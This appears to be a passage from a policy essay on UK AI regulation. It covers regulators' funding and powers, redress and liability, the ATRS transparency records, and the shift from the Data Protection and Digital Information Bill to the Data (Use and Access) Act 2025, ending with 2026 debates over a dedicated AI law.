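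People in Britain can read the EU summaries too, so Britain gets part of the benefit without passing a law. But British regulators cannot enforce the European rules, and a company that sells only in Britain does not have to follow them. Copying the EU's requirements would solve both problems, and several AI providers told the UK government that close alignment could simplify their obligations. Others worried that a separate British regime would mean extra costs, especially for small developers. That concern is a good reason not to create a different form for Britain, but a much weaker reason to refuse the summary that a developer has already written for the EU.

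## Regulators' money and powers, redress, and data protection law

The Open Data Institute (ODI) supported the white paper conditionally, because the white paper's five principles depend on regulators having the staff and powers to apply them. Similarly, a law requiring developers to describe their training data would achieve little unless a regulator had people who could understand the descriptions and the power to demand missing information. In its 2023 blog post, the ODI wanted more detail about regulators' funding, their statutory powers and the help they would get from the central functions.

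These conditions depend on one another. If the financial regulator had fifty machine learning specialists and the equality regulator had two, a bank's lending model would get a thorough inspection and a recruitment tool almost none, even if both ran on the same foundation model. More staff would not help the equality regulator if it had no right to see the developer's records. Even with enough staff and powers, two regulators could give the same company contradictory instructions, so somebody has to coordinate them.

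The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law, said more bluntly that the new regime would fail if regulators, itself included, did not get proper funding, Computer Weekly reported in 2023. The EHRC had an interest in asking for a bigger budget, but it was also one of the bodies that would have to put the regime into practice.

Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data, went further than the ODI in its own response. It agreed that regulators lacked legal and financial power, but also called the plan narrow and technocratic because the white paper neglected civil society groups and did not explain how regulators would act on the public's views. More money would not solve that problem, since a well-funded regulator can still set its priorities without consulting the people affected.

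### What the government offered in 2024

In its February 2024 reply, the UK government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. It asked some of them to publish AI plans by 30 April, covering the risks in their field, the skills they had and needed, and their work for the next 12 months. It also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators by spring 2024.

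The government did not introduce the duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. Many respondents saw benefits in a duty, though some accepted that starting without one would leave useful flexibility. The government said it would keep the question under review and base its decision partly on the regulators' plans and the review of their powers.

The government also argued for waiting to legislate on AI more generally, because binding rules introduced too early might fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It would consider a law only if it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. It would also need to be confident that the law would reduce those risks without unduly harming innovation and competition.

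This argument is reasonable for technical rules on AI developers, but it doesn't apply to regulators' budgets. The equality regulator needs people who understand recruitment software whatever Parliament later decides about foundation models. Hiring them early would also have given ministers better evidence about whether existing powers were enough.

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body on data and AI, rejected the case for waiting. Its associate director Michael Birtwistle called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", meaning that ministers had equipped themselves to watch for risks but not to prevent them. He pointed out that a law would probably take a year or more to pass, about as long as ChatGPT and similar systems had taken to spread across the world.

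The staffing figures in the government's reply support his description. The department had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at its new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. It planned to have more than 270 in 2024. The government could build expertise quickly when it wanted to, but it did so mostly at the centre.

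The Open Data Institute welcomed the £10 million for regulators but said it was significantly less than existing regulators needed to acquire the necessary skills. It also wanted the government to urgently finish the review of regulators' powers and say how it would fill any gaps.

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. An equal split of the £10 million would have given each about £770,000, which might pay for ten specialists for a year but would not sustain a team after that.

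### Money and powers since then

It is unclear how much of the £10 million reached regulators, or what they spent it on. Regulators published their plans, which the UK Government collected in *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI*. But in January 2025, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford again recommended that the government commit to funding regulators' AI capabilities. He did so in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the new Labour government had commissioned. Ministers endorsed all 50 of its recommendations.

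The reason for funding regulators had changed by then. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* reports that Clifford wanted regulators to publish each year how they had enabled innovation and growth through AI. He suggested that if they did too little, the government could consider a central body with the power to override sector rules for trials of AI products. Malcolm Dowden, of the same law firm, warned that a regulator that put people's rights first might be sidelined. The ODI had asked for regulators with "teeth", but a regulator has less reason to use its enforcement powers if it must report on how much growth it has enabled.

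Regulators were still short of money in February 2026, when three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said a lack of resources was the biggest hurdle to regulating AI. Computer Weekly reported that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson said was equivalent to a 35% cut.

The regulators told the committee that equality law already gave them most of the powers they needed to deal with discrimination by AI. But they lacked staff, so much of their enforcement came after the harm. They wanted a body to coordinate their work and opposed a single AI regulator, arguing that specialists understand their own sectors best. They may be right, but they could also lose work and money to a new regulator.

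The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed with them about regulators' powers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, it called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. The steering committee that was promised for spring 2024 had evidently not filled that role. The Joint Committee also found that regulators could not test AI systems before release or stop the release of one that posed an unacceptable risk. The government does not appear to have published the results of its own review of regulators' powers.

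Both views fit the fictional case of Ms Smith, the job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool. The EHRC could already act against the accountancy firm that used the tool, and with more staff it might have examined such tools before she applied. But the underlying foundation model came from a company abroad, and even with more staff the EHRC could not have stopped that company from releasing it.

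### Redress, liability and public sector algorithms

Redress means correcting a decision that harmed someone or compensating them for it. In its evidence on the government's data protection reforms, *Data Protection and Digital Information (no. 2) bill* (2023), the ODI said that redress is difficult with AI partly because people often cannot detect discrimination by an algorithm, since the unfairness may be visible only across a whole population. A system that relies on complaints will therefore miss most of the harm.

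The government used Ms Smith's case to illustrate how liability can fall on the wrong company. It did not propose changing who is liable, but it promised to continue its analysis, which might eventually extend to companies that host data or provide cloud computing. The ODI had called for attention to the problem because harms from technology fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, and it was pleased that ministers had acknowledged it.

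Little seems to have changed since. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in 2026 that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems. Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among the gaps in AI regulation.

Redress is harder still where no regulator is in charge. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the workplace, tax and benefits as examples, and said the government's 2024 reply did nothing about them. For tax and benefits, people can at least get some information from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a standard form in which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools in decisions. In its reply, the government required all departments to use the ATRS and planned to extend this to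 the wider public sector over time.

The ODI questioned how the government would enforce the requirement to publish Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records. The government had earlier consulted on a legal duty for public bodies to report their use of algorithms, but left it out of its data protection bill even though most respondents had agreed with it. The ODI's concern proved justified. In March 2025, the Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that public bodies had published only 33 ATRS records by that January. They have added more since, but the requirement still rests on government policy, so a department that ignores it breaks no law.

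### The data protection bill

In the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, the ODI objected most often to the treatment of two safeguards:

- A data protection officer advises an organisation on data protection law, checks that it complies, and deals with the regulator and the public. Public bodies must have one, as must organisations that monitor people or use sensitive data on a large scale.
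- A data protection impact assessment is a written study of how a project could harm the people whose data it uses, and how to reduce the risk. An organisation must carry one out before it starts any project likely to put people at high risk.

The bill would have replaced the officer with a senior manager, and the impact assessment with a simpler one. The ODI overstated the change when it told MPs that impact assessments "will no longer be needed", but it defended them well. An assessment makes an organisation think about its data at the start, when it is still easy to change course. The ODI cited research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, in which people who had shared data during the pandemic valued these assessments because they made projects transparent and won support inside organisations.

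The ODI's argument linking these safeguards to AI is weaker. In its 2023 blog post, it warned that weakening data infrastructure could harm the AI that relies on it. But both safeguards apply only to personal data, and an impact assessment mainly covers risks to people, not whether a dataset is complete. The government conflated data quality with data protection in its 2024 reply, and the ODI came close to doing the same here.

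The ODI's better argument is that people are less willing to share information with organisations they do not trust, so weaker safeguards could eventually leave AI developers with less data and with little from the most distrustful groups. The ODI had research showing that trust affects the value of data. This does not establish that data protection officers in particular produce that trust, and most people have probably never heard of them.

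The UK government argued that the bill would reduce burdens on people and businesses and make the rules on automated decisions clearer. Existing law generally allowed a computer to make a significant decision about someone without human involvement only if the person had consented, a contract made it necessary or another law permitted it. The government thought these rules were so confusing that they put companies off useful technology. The bill would allow such decisions in more circumstances, but people would still have the right to be told about a decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in.

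The ODI replied that this put the burden on the person harmed. Ms Smith would have to learn that software had rejected her, understand that she could object, and then persuade the firm to look again. The government's safeguards help only people with the time and confidence to do this.

The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the July 2024 election. Labour replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also contained the compromise on copyright. The new government kept some of the old reforms and dropped others:

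| Subject | The 2022–24 bill | The 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection officers | Replaced with a senior manager | Existing requirement kept |
| Impact assessments | Replaced with a simpler assessment | Existing requirement kept |
| People's requests to see their own data | Easier for organisations to refuse | Existing grounds for refusal kept, but searches need only be reasonable and proportionate |
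| Fully automated decisions | Allowed more widely, with safeguards | Much the same, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Independence of the data protection regulator | Ministers could set its strategic priorities | Power dropped |

The ODI therefore got what it wanted on the two safeguards it had mentioned most, though many others had also opposed the bill. It lost on automated decisions, which matter more for AI. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act had "decimated" people's protections against them. That is too strong, since people can still contest a decision, but the change went in the direction the ODI had opposed. The committee wanted the rules strengthened again, and its report *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) added that having a human in the loop does not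 by itself make that person's involvement meaningful.

### A duty or an AI bill

By December 2026 regulators still had no legal duty to have due regard to the five principles. Glitch's *AI*, a briefing from a digital rights charity, notes that the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in its latest King's Speech, which would strengthen regulators' duty to support economic growth. If the bill passes, a regulator short of staff will have a legal reason to put growth ahead of principles that exist only as guidance.

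The same speech contained no AI bill, although Labour had promised in 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a much broader law. It wanted stricter duties for riskier systems, a ban on the most dangerous uses, due diligence throughout the supply chain, and a single independent regulator that could impose sanctions and receive concerns from the public. The committee also wanted lighter requirements for low-risk systems, so its proposal was not the blanket regulation the white paper had warned against.

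A separate campaign wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Later that month the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

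The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due on 14 November. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), from campaigners and experts and dated 1 December, complains that no reply had appeared. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government published one on 20 November, in which it emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators.

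Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that he wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain passes a dedicated AI law. He hopes to get that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what this "Manchester Compact" would cover: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of the technology for the public good. Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to come sooner, but the government has no timetable for a bill.

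The UK has good reason to seek international agreement on the most advanced models, because their developers work across borders and British law has limited power over companies abroad. This is a much weaker reason to delay help for people like Ms Smith, because Parliament could give her a better route to redress, and ministers could give the EHRC more staff, without waiting for the G20.
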